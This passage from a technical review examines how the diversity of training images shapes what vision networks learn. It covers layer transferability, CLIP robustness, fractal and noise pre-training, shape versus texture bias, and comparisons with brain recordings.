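Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, used freezing to measure how general each layer is. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. Then, for each *n* from 1 to 7, they did the following:

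1. Copy the first *n* layers of the A network into a new network and freeze them.
2. Give the remaining layers random weights and train them on B.
3. Compare the result with the network trained on B from the start, which reached 62.5% accuracy.

A drop in accuracy could mean that the copied features are too specific to A. But neighbouring layers that learn together can also come to depend on each other in ways that new layers fail to relearn, which Yosinski and colleagues call fragile co-adaptation. To measure this separately, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from the B network itself. Those features suit B already, so any loss must come from splitting the layers. If *acc*(B) is the original accuracy, and *acc*(A*n*B) and *acc*(B*n*B) are the accuracies with *n* frozen layers from A and from B, the total loss has two parts:

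*acc*(B) − *acc*(A*n*B) = [*acc*(B) − *acc*(B*n*B)] + [*acc*(B*n*B) − *acc*(A*n*B)]

The first bracket is the loss from splitting, and the second is the loss from specific features.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. The loss was slight at layer 3 and larger from layer 4 onwards. At layers 3 to 5, most of it came from splitting the network, because the control, which reused B's own layers, also did badly there. At layers 6 and 7, the control had nearly recovered, and most of the loss came from features specific to the original task. Without the control, the middle layers would have looked much more specialised than they were.

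How well features transfer also depends on how similar the two tasks are. Random halves of ImageNet are similar; each contains about half of the 13 kinds of cat, for example. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put 551 mostly man-made classes in one half and 449 natural ones in the other, the accuracy loss from copying every layer up to the last one tested was 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves. Even these features worked better than random weights, which reduced accuracy to near chance when used in three or more layers.

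When all the layers kept learning, networks that started with layers trained on A did better on B than the original B network by an average of 1.6 percentage points. Copying layers from B and training for just as long gave no such benefit. Training on A therefore still helped after long retraining on B, but A had added both new classes and new photographs, and this experiment doesn't separate their effects.

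### Fewer photographs or fewer classes

Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, varied the two separately. They pre-trained AlexNet on altered versions of ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on other collections. On one task, finding objects in photographs from the PASCAL collection, the network scored 58.3 out of 100 after pre-training on the full ImageNet and 41.3 when it started from random weights.

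Halving the number of photographs per class lowered the score only to 57.0, and halving the number again lowered it to 54.6. Keeping all the photographs but merging the 1,000 labels into 127 broader ones gave a score of 55.5. The network trained on broad labels also learned finer distinctions than its labels required. Classifying photographs by their nearest neighbours in its features gave an accuracy on the fine classes only about 15% lower than that of a network trained on those classes. The variety of the photographs evidently shaped the features even where the labels did not record it.

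A network trained on 250 classes of 1,000 photographs each scored 54.8 on object detection, while one trained on 1,000 classes of 250 photographs each scored 52.5. On scene classification, the network trained on more classes did better, at 46.7% compared with 45.7%. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) notes that other studies of the trade-off between the number of classes and the number of photographs per class had reached conflicting conclusions, as one would expect if the effect is small and depends on the task.

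Training on more varied images could also reduce accuracy. Huh and colleagues divided ImageNet into a group of mostly inanimate objects and a group of mostly living things. They trained one network on a single group and another on both, then retrained only the last layer of the second network to classify the single group. The first network classified that group more accurately. When they split the classes at random, so that related classes such as dog breeds were in both groups, training on both groups improved accuracy.

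These results count against the idea that more classes always produce better features, but they do not show what happens when the data lacks diversity altogether. Even the fixed-budget set with the fewest classes had 125. Fine-tuning can also repair poor features, and Huh and colleagues suggest that their test tasks may have been too similar to ImageNet. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) still cites the result to justify a benchmark with only 50 training photographs per ImageNet class.

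### Robustness to new kinds of photograph

A network can transfer well on average and still fail when the photographs change. Ordinary ImageNet networks lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, while CLIP loses about 6. Networks that are more accurate on the original test also tend to be more accurate on the new one, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Effective robustness does so:

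ρ(*f*) = *acc*₂(*f*) − β(*acc*₁(*f*))

Here *acc*₁ and *acc*₂ are a network's accuracies on the original and changed photographs, and β(*acc*₁) is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same *acc*₁ reach on the changed photographs. If ordinary networks that score 75% on the original photographs score 63% on the changed ones, a network that scores 75% and 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

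Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated where CLIP's robustness comes from. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained some networks on the captions and others on the class labels. Both groups of networks were about equally robust, but much less robust than the original CLIP.

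They then took 15 million other Flickr photographs, on which CLIP training does produce extra robustness, and pre-trained a network on them without any text. To teach it the ImageNet classes, they labeled about 11% of the photographs by searching the captions for class names. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet, close to the 37.9% of a CLIP network trained on the same collection, and had similar effective robustness. Robustness therefore depended on which photographs were used rather than on the captions. The size of the collection probably does not explain the result, because earlier studies had found that training on random subsets changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

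Fang and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater diversity of the web photographs. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared whole collections, which also differ in style and selection, and they did not vary diversity by measured amounts. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The 2025 CLIP study that added image domains one at a time comes closer to a direct test, and it found that the benefit depended heavily on which domain was added.

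In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the pre-training data more systematically. They fine-tuned each network to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, then measured its effective robustness on photographs from cameras not in the training data.

| What varied in pre-training | Comparison | Effect on robustness |
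|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 5,000 to 150,000 | More images helped; 5,000 were no better than no pre-training |
| Fineness of labels | 1,000 classes merged into as few as 5 | Small losses, but 5 classes still helped |
| Subject matter | Inanimate objects or animals | Almost none |
| Number of classes, with 60,000 images in total | Four times as many classes, or four times as many images per class | None |
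| Variety within each class | 4, 8 or 12 subclasses | None |
| Source | ImageNet, wildlife and plant photographs, or fractals | Both kinds of photograph did equally well; fractals did worse |

The number of images mattered most, and variety within a class had no effect over the range tested. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that more diversity brings little benefit once the data has enough, and they point out that their result would not hold for a dataset that repeated one image. This is compatible with the "diverse enough" wording of the diversity hypothesis, but the experiments did not establish how much diversity is enough. Most of the experiments also used a single wildlife task. On a collection of satellite images, pre-training gave no comparable gain in robustness.

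The number of images mattered here and not for CLIP, but the two studies tested robustness on different tasks. Fang and colleagues used variants of ImageNet, while Ramanujan and colleagues first fine-tuned every network on about 130,000 wildlife photographs. After that fine-tuning, CLIP networks pre-trained on 400 million images were no more robust than networks of the same accuracy pre-trained on ImageNet. An advantage that comes from more varied data can therefore disappear on another task.

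### A million crops of one photograph

In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) made about 1.28 million training images from a single source image. They cut out patches, some as small as a thousandth of the picture, then rotated, flipped, rescaled and recoloured them. One of their training methods, DeepCluster, needs no labels. It repeatedly groups the images by the network's current features, then trains the network to predict each image's group.

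The table shows how accurately a linear probe on each of AlexNet's five convolutional layers could classify ImageNet photographs, in per cent.

| Training data | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |
| One photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 photographs | 19.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
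| 1.28 million photographs, no labels | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| 1.28 million photographs, with labels | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

When networks were trained without labels, a single photograph produced first-layer features as good as those learned from many photographs, and second-layer features that were nearly as good. From the third layer on, using more photographs clearly helped.

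This result is weaker evidence against diverse data than it looks, because the patches varied in some ways. They contain edges and textures at many sizes and angles, but only the few objects in the original picture. In a smaller experiment with another training method, a first layer trained on identical copies of one image scored 57.9% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, against 57.8% for random weights. Random rescaling alone raised this to 67.9%. The result from patches fits the "at that level of abstraction" clause of the hypothesis well, because the data varied at the level of edges and textures, and the layers that handle those were the ones that transferred.

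The features themselves are partly consistent with this. In a network trained with a different method on one photograph, Asano and colleagues inspected randomly chosen units and found some that detected edges in the first layer and patterns such as grids and leopard skin in later ones, but none that detected particular objects, such as dog faces. However, networks trained without labels on a million photographs also tend to lack object detectors, so the training task may be responsible rather than the single photograph. The table supports this explanation, because at the fifth layer labels added 20 percentage points and the extra photographs added only about 10.

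### Fractals and noise

Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues (2021), in *Pre-training without Natural Images*, pre-trained a network on fractals instead of photographs. A program drew each fractal using two to eight rules. Each rule moves a point **x** to *A***x** + **b**, where the matrix *A* rotates and stretches and the vector **b** shifts. The program picked a rule at random, moved the point, drew a dot and repeated this many thousands of times. Each set of rules defined a category, and small changes to its numbers produced different images of that category. The network's task was to tell 1,000 categories apart.

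On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, fine-tuning after fractal pre-training gave 75.7% accuracy, compared with 62.7% for training from scratch and 84.6% for ImageNet pre-training. Raising the number of fractal categories from 16 to 1,000, with 1,000 images in each, improved accuracy by 16.0 points. Raising the number of images per category from 16 to 1,000, with 1,000 categories, improved it by 8.9 points. Both series start with 16,000 images and end with the same million, so pre-training on 1,000 categories of 16 images must have given accuracy about 7 points higher than pre-training on 16 categories of 1,000 images.

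That is a clear advantage for variety over repetition, although the number of labels also changed. Huh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for variety, but their comparisons never went below 125 classes. Both results could hold if the number of classes matters a great deal when it is very small and much less when it is larger. The total number of images may matter less for fractals than for photographs. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of only 1,000 fractal images that pre-trains networks about as well as the original million, or better.

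Freezing the fractal network in stages again showed that early layers transfer best. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 72.0% with the first two of five blocks of layers frozen and 68.0% with three, still better than training from scratch. It fell to 56.2% with four blocks frozen and 24.7% with all five. Kataoka and colleagues did not run the control that Yosinski's group used, so some of the loss at the intermediate stages may come from splitting co-adapted layers. With all five blocks frozen, only the final classifier was new, so the 24.7% is better evidence that the last features were specific to fractals.

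Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, compared many kinds of artificial image, including overlapping random shapes, noise with the colours and spatial frequencies typical of photographs, and the output of an untrained image generator. They pre-trained networks without labels on 1.3 million images of a single kind, then fitted a linear probe for ImageNet. Images from the untrained generator gave the highest accuracy of any single kind, 38.1%, compared with 67.5% for ImageNet photographs and 4.4% for a network with random weights. An endless supply of new images from that generator raised accuracy to 38.9%, and mixing four kinds of image raised it to 40.1%.

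Networks trained on more varied artificial images tended to be more accurate. Recall, which measures how much of the range of real photographs a dataset covers, correlated with accuracy at 0.83. Precision, which measures the extent to which its images fall within that range, correlated with accuracy at −0.67. Images from a 3D game environment, for example, look fairly realistic but cover very little of the range. Among datasets with similar recall, more realistic ones did slightly better.

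Baradad and colleagues measured a dataset's diversity as the determinant of the covariance matrix of its images' features, which is roughly the volume the dataset fills in feature space. This is one candidate for the independent measure of "diverse enough" that Hilton and colleagues lacked. But the features came from Inception, a network trained on photographs, so the measure mostly captures variation that matters in photographs, and a threshold based on it might not carry over to CoinRun.

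One of the simplest datasets, made up of overlapping upright squares, illustrates the hypothesis for low-level features. The network trained on it learned features that responded only to horizontal and vertical patterns. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Noise Pretraining for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) applies several of the same kinds of noise to a different problem from object recognition, training networks that each represent one image or video.

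### Two years of one child's surroundings

Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, trained networks without labels on 194 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 30 months. The footage shows the same few places and people repeatedly. Across nine classification and segmentation tasks, the networks averaged 69.7% of the performance achieved with ImageNet training, compared with 18.6% for networks with random weights.

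Training on a random tenth of ImageNet also gave 69.7%, with about 128,000 photographs rather than about 3.5 million video frames, so each photograph seems to have been much more useful than a frame. However, some of the tasks used ImageNet or similar photographs, which favours networks trained on them. Training on two hundred hours of short YouTube clips gave 74.5%, a surprisingly small improvement over video from one child's life, given how much more varied the clips are.

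Networks trained on the child's video responded more to backgrounds and less to objects, and did worse on a test of recognising objects against changing backgrounds. Networks trained on small subsets of ImageNet had a similar weakness. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may learn to ignore backgrounds only after training on objects shown against many of them. If so, more hours of video from the same kitchen would not help much, because they would add few new backgrounds for each object.

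### When colour makes "same or different" too easy

In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) studied the more abstract feature of whether two objects in an image are identical. They fine-tuned each network on one of four kinds of object, then tested it on all four. Each training set had 6,400 images made from 1,200 objects, so the appearance of the objects varied between sets while the number of objects and images stayed fixed.

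A vision transformer pre-trained with CLIP and fine-tuned on plain black squiggles reached 99.6% accuracy on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. When fine-tuned on the photographs instead, it reached 100% on new photographs and 99.8% on coloured shapes, but only 68.0% on characters and 50.0% (chance) on squiggles.

The photographs varied in more ways than the squiggles did, yet they produced the less general feature. This is probably because different objects in the photographs usually differ in colour or texture, so a network can get the right answer by comparing those properties instead of shapes. The squiggles have no colour or texture to compare. As with the coin in CoinRun, the useful variety was the kind that makes a shortcut fail. The result was not completely reliable, since one of the five squiggle runs generalised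 much less well.

Pre-training also mattered. Networks trained from scratch on squiggles did no better than chance on new squiggles. Before any fine-tuning, a linear probe on CLIP's features could tell same from different with 80% to 100% accuracy on new objects of the kind it was fitted to. CLIP therefore seems to have held much of the necessary information before Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the choice of training objects affected which part of that information it came to use.

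### Useful features without names

A linear probe can't tell whether the units in a layer are interpretable. If a rotation *Q* mixes the units of a layer *f(x)*, a probe with weights *w* can use the weights *Qw* instead and give exactly the same result, because

(*Qw*) · (*Qf(x)*) = *w · f(x)*

Bau and colleagues removed most of the concept detectors from a layer of AlexNet by rotating its representation, but the rotated layer would be just as useful to a linear probe as the original.

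Units that are easy to name can also transfer badly. The output units of an ImageNet classifier are the easiest to name, because each has a label such as "tabby cat", but they are tied to ImageNet's list of classes. The edge detectors in the first layer, however, are easy to recognise and useful for almost any photograph. Transfer studies can test whether varied data produces general features, which is the first step in Hilton and colleagues' argument. To test the second step, from general features to interpretable ones, people have to look at the features.

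## Texture, shape and the kind of images a network sees

A network can transfer well to a new task and still recognise cats by cues that people hardly use. Researchers have tested for such differences using cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. They then varied the training images to find out why networks rely more on one cue than the other.

### The cue-conflict test

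Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side, in 16 everyday categories. They used only photographs that all four ImageNet-trained networks they tested classified correctly. They combined these using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. Ten people and the four networks then chose a category for each image. Nobody told the participants to look for shape or texture.

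If *n*ₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and *n*ₜ the number that match the texture, then

shape bias = *n*ₛ / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₜ)

Suppose a network picks the shape category for 120 of the 1,280 images, the texture category for 360 and some other category for the remaining 800. Its shape bias is 120/480, or 0.25, because the 800 other answers are not counted.

People had a shape bias of 0.96. The networks scored 0.43 (AlexNet), 0.31 (GoogLeNet), 0.22 (ResNet-50) and 0.17 (VGG-16). For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's first choice was "Indian elephant", and none of its top three choices was a cat.

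### Repainting the training images

To find out whether the training images were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues made a second version of ImageNet, called Stylized-ImageNet. They used a program to repaint each photograph once, in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434, so the new dataset was no larger than the original. They then took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet to rely on texture and trained it further on Stylized-ImageNet. After this training, its shape bias was 0.81.

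In ordinary photographs, elephants have elephant skin, so a detector for that texture lowers the loss. After the repainting, an elephant is as likely as a teapot to have any given texture. In symbols,

*p*(label | texture) = *p*(label)

A detector that responds only to the painted texture can no longer lower the loss, so training doesn't reinforce it. Repainting leaves the outline mostly intact, and the outline still predicts the label.

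Geirhos and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that can only use small patches of an image. A BagNet with patches 9 pixels wide had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the repainted ones. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, which can use the whole image, fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Random guessing would give 0.5%, so the repainting evidently left a few useful local cues.

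The shape-based features also transferred better. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted images had the right label in its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, while the one trained on ordinary photographs had it there for 16.4% of repainted images. Texture is still useful on ordinary photographs, where the top label was correct 60.2% of the time for the network trained only on repainted images, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. Training on both collections and then fine-tuning on ImageNet gave 76.7%.

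These results fit the reasoning behind the diversity hypothesis better than its wording. The hypothesis ties diversity to features at the same level of abstraction, but here the diversity was in the number of textures per category, and it led the network to rely on shape. This worked because varying the textures broke a shortcut, as placing the coin randomly does in CoinRun. The experiment doesn't show that the new features were easier to name, because nobody inspected individual units.

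### Crops, colours and blur

Convolutional networks can learn shape readily when the labels require it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether shape is harder for them to learn than texture, using images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

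Random cropping, a common training technique, partly explains the texture bias. Training programs usually show a network a random crop of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, so that it never sees exactly the same image twice. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of only 19.5% when trained this way, compared with 28.4% when every crop came from the centre. A small crop often cuts through an animal's outline but leaves plenty of fur, so the added variety strengthened the texture bias by making shape less reliable than texture as a cue.

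Hermann and colleagues then altered colours, blurred images and added noise, which disturb surface appearance more than outline. Each row of the table adds one change to those in the rows above. The figures are percentages, and the first two columns are shares of all the cue-conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
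| Random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + altered colours | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations applied more often | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The number of original photographs stayed the same. The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias doesn't come only from a loss of texture recognition. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points on ImageNet, where texture helps to separate categories with similar outlines, such as breeds of dog.

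### Billions of images

Training on much larger image collections initially seemed to be closing the gap between networks and people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported a shape bias of 0.87 for a transformer trained on about 4 billion images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, the highest score for any vision network at the time. The network was also far larger than its predecessors, so the score can't be attributed to the images alone.

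Later measurements show that the score also depends on how much fine detail the test images contain. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* reports a score of 0.60 for a large OpenCLIP network trained on about 2 billion captioned images. Blurring the test images raised this to 0.96, matching the human score, with no change to the network's weights. The image generator Imagen scores 0.99, but it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and shrinking OpenCLIP's test images to that size raised its score to 0.91. Imagen's high score may therefore come mostly from losing fine detail rather than from what it learned by generating images. For the same reason, scores from networks with different input sizes are hard to compare.

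Attaching a vision network to a language model doesn't reliably make it favour shape either. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), one version of InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, scored 68% for shape bias. GPT-4V had one of the lowest scores, and models with larger language models did not reliably score higher. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks still relied mostly on texture in a new set of cue-conflict images, while training with guidance from language shifted them markedly towards shape.

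A high shape bias also doesn't mean that a network recognises whole objects. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests this with pairs of generated images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form one object in one arrangement, such as a wolf, and a different object in another, such as an elephant. A network gets credit only if it recognises both, so it has to use the arrangement of the pieces. Guessing among the nine categories would get both right about 1.2% of the time.

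A transformer trained with ordinary labels scored 23.6% on this test and a SigLIP transformer scored 77.8%, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Broad web data may have helped SigLIP, but so may learning from captions instead of labels. Training on stylised images greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. It evidently makes a network rely less on texture without teaching it much about how the parts of an object fit together.

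### A visual diet modelled on infancy

Babies see blurred, faint and nearly colourless images, and their sight takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues imitated this in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) by degrading training images heavily at first and then less and less. Their schedule, the developmental visual diet, follows published measurements of visual acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity from birth to age 25.

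For acuity, a program blurs each image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the formula gives a blur width of about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision, which is very poor, and 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision. For colour, the program mixes the image with a grey version of itself:

*Iₜ* = (1 − *Sₜ*) *I*_grey + *Sₜ* *I*_colour

Here *Sₜ* is the sensitivity to colour at age *t*, which rises from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult. For contrast, the program splits the image into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail, and deletes every component with less power than a threshold:

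*Tₜ* = *P*_max β (1 − *Cₜ*) / max(*t*/λ, 1)

*P*_max is the power of the strongest component, *Cₜ* is contrast sensitivity, from 0 to 1, at an age of *t* months, and β and λ are constants. If *Cₜ* is 0 and β is 0.0001, the program deletes every component with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest component's power. The threshold falls to zero as sensitivity reaches 1.

Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on mini-ecoset, with 280,000 images, and on ecoset, with 1.5 million images in 565 categories. They reported three versions of the diet, which differ in settings such as how slowly sight matures. The table gives each version's shape bias on ordinary, unblurred cue-conflict images.

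| Training | Months of development per pass through the data | Mini-ecoset | Ecoset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | – | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| DVD-P, favouring accuracy | 4 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B, a compromise | 2 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S, favouring shape | 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

On ecoset, DVD-P was slightly more accurate than ordinary training (65.0% against 63.0%), while DVD-B was 4.3 percentage points less accurate. Lu and colleagues picked the three versions after comparing the shape bias and accuracy of many settings on mini-ecoset, which could inflate the scores on that dataset. But they used the same settings on ecoset and ImageNet without further tuning, and the pattern held. The compromise version also raised shape bias in eight other network designs.

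Most of the effect came from contrast. Shape bias was 0.34 with ordinary training and 0.85 with the full diet. With only parts of the diet, it was 0.73 for contrast alone, 0.41 for acuity alone and 0.44 for acuity and colour together. Earlier work had concentrated on blur. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong low-frequency components carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry mostly texture. Blur keeps both, but the contrast threshold removes the weak ones.

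The order of the images mattered too. Shuffling the same degradations in time lowered shape bias, especially after the early part of training. A measure of diversity based only on which images a network sees would not capture this difference. The early images are arguably less varied than ordinary ones, since blur and missing colour make pictures more alike. The diet seems to increase shape bias largely by withholding texture while the first features form.

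Lu and colleagues also tested networks on scenes whose elements are arranged into an abstract shape. DVD-S, trained on ImageNet, identified the shape in 36.2% of images, compared with 8.7% for ordinary training and 14.3% for training on stylised images. This is better evidence of shape recognition than the cue-conflict score alone, though DVD-S still failed to identify the shape in most images.

### Varied lighting, materials and viewpoints

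Children also see the same objects in changing light and from many angles, whereas ImageNet usually has one photograph of each. In *Improving Generalization by Mimicking the Human Visual Diet*, Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this diversity by rendering images of furnished rooms in which they could change the lighting, materials or viewpoint separately. They divided the conditions for each property into five non-overlapping sets, such as five sets of 50 materials. They trained networks on one to four of the sets, keeping the total number of training images the same, and tested them on the fifth.

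| Property varied | Accuracy after training on one set | Accuracy after training on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Materials | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Viewpoint | 0.63 | 0.73 |

This is a cleaner test of diversity than most comparisons between image collections, because the number of images and the task stayed the same. All the networks had already trained on ImageNet, so the gains came on top of what they had learned there. Results were similar for photographs of toy-like objects that the researchers had altered or taken from several angles, where accuracy on unseen materials rose from 0.36 to 0.96.

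Like the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, varied materials make surface appearance a poor guide to the label. Madan and colleagues didn't run a cue-conflict test, so their networks may have learned to rely on shape, or may have been trained on materials closer to the unseen ones. Viewpoint remained the hardest property, perhaps because a new angle changes an object's outline.

Many views of one object may still matter for learning shape in the first place. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained transformers on the visual experience of simulated agents moving through a world. The networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape. Using controlled experiments, Pandey and colleagues traced this shift to seeing the same object from many angles. The variety of views of an object is separate from the number of objects or places,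 which was small in the head-camera video of one child.

Madan and colleagues found that surroundings also helped. A ResNet with a second stream for the whole scene reached 0.95 under unseen lighting, compared with 0.85 for one given only the object. This shows that context is useful when objects keep their usual surroundings. People use context too, but it can become a shortcut, as when a network recognizes a cow by the grass behind it.

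### Does the test measure texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test is a misleading measure of these networks. The supposed texture in its images includes colours and pieces of outline. This texture covers the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the image. People in the original study answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

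Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the formula gives the same score to a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could output any of the 1,000 labels, they recognised only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures in the cue-conflict images. Restricting the output to the test's own categories raised these figures to 20% and 30%, so many of the answers behind the usual scores are not the networks' highest-ranked labels out of all 1,000.

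Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut images into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that kept strong edges, and removed colour by converting images to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the original images.

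| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| CLIP transformer | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more from the finer shuffling than from the smoothing, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. In a 224-pixel image, the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse grid and 37 in the fine one. The network performed fairly well with the larger pieces and badly with the smaller ones, as it would if it relied more on parts of objects, such as a head or a wheel, than on fur or the whole outline.

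But the treatments weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter kept about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffling kept only about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have hurt the network more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The results show that local structure matters a great deal, but not precisely how its importance compares with that of texture.

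Kim and colleagues built another test that uses separate images for shape and texture. On this test, the standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. OpenCLIP and DINOv2 networks preferred shape. The test measures how well a network recognises each cue on its own, so it doesn't directly show which cue the network relies on when both are present.

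These experiments contradict the claim that ImageNet networks are texture-biased by nature, and they cast doubt on even the weaker claim that the networks mainly use texture. But the basic ResNet-50 still lost more accuracy than people did under every treatment, and it depended much more on small-scale structure. The modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy the ResNet-50 kept after fine shuffling, although some modern augmentations resemble the shuffling and may have prepared the network for it.

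The evidence that training images affect which cues a network uses also still holds, because it doesn't depend on the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design from scratch, with the same basic procedure, on different kinds of image. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture. Texture may well be the right cue to learn for satellite images, since fields and residential areas have few distinctive outlines.

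## Comparisons with human judgements and brain activity

Tests of shape and texture measure only a network's answers. Researchers can also show the same pictures to a network and to a person or monkey, then compare the network's activations with brain recordings. Most of these comparisons concern the ventral visual stream, a chain of brain areas that supports object recognition. Its first area, V1, responds to simple elements such as edges. V4 is partway along, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end, responds to more complex things such as objects and faces.

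A feature can match brain activity without being interpretable, so most of this work is only indirect evidence about the diversity hypothesis. It does test whether training on varied images leads networks to learn features that are also useful to another visual system.

### Objects, scenes and faces

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) changed the image collection but kept the network design and training method the same. The network was a version of AlexNet that learned without labels. For each photograph, a program made five altered copies by cropping, rescaling and recolouring it. The network learned to place the five copies close together in a 128-dimensional space and far from the 4,096 images it had seen most recently. The task doesn't use categories, so it works equally well for faces, scenes or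 any other images.

More variety could have helped by producing richer features. It could also have done harm, if the centred, close-up objects in ImageNet are what a network needs to see. Konkle and Alvarez trained six networks to find out:

- one on ImageNet, as a baseline;
- one on photographs of objects from another collection, OpenImages;
- one on scenes from Places;
- one on faces only;
- one on a mixture of objects, scenes and faces, with as many images per pass as ImageNet;
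- one on the same mixture with three times as many images per pass.

They compared these networks with functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track blood flow in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. One set of test pictures showed eight items at five orientations each, and the other showed 72 everyday inanimate objects. For each voxel, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to predict the voxel's response. They then used these predictions to estimate how similar a brain region's responses to different pictures should be, and correlated the estimates with the similarities measured in the recordings.

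Changing the image collection shifted the correlation by less than 0.044 on average. The largest gain over ImageNet was 0.040 and the largest loss was 0.202. The network trained only on faces was the clear exception, predicting responses to the eight rotated items significantly worse than the baseline in the middle and later parts of the stream. But on the 72 everyday objects, it matched the baseline in the later part and was only slightly worse in the middle.

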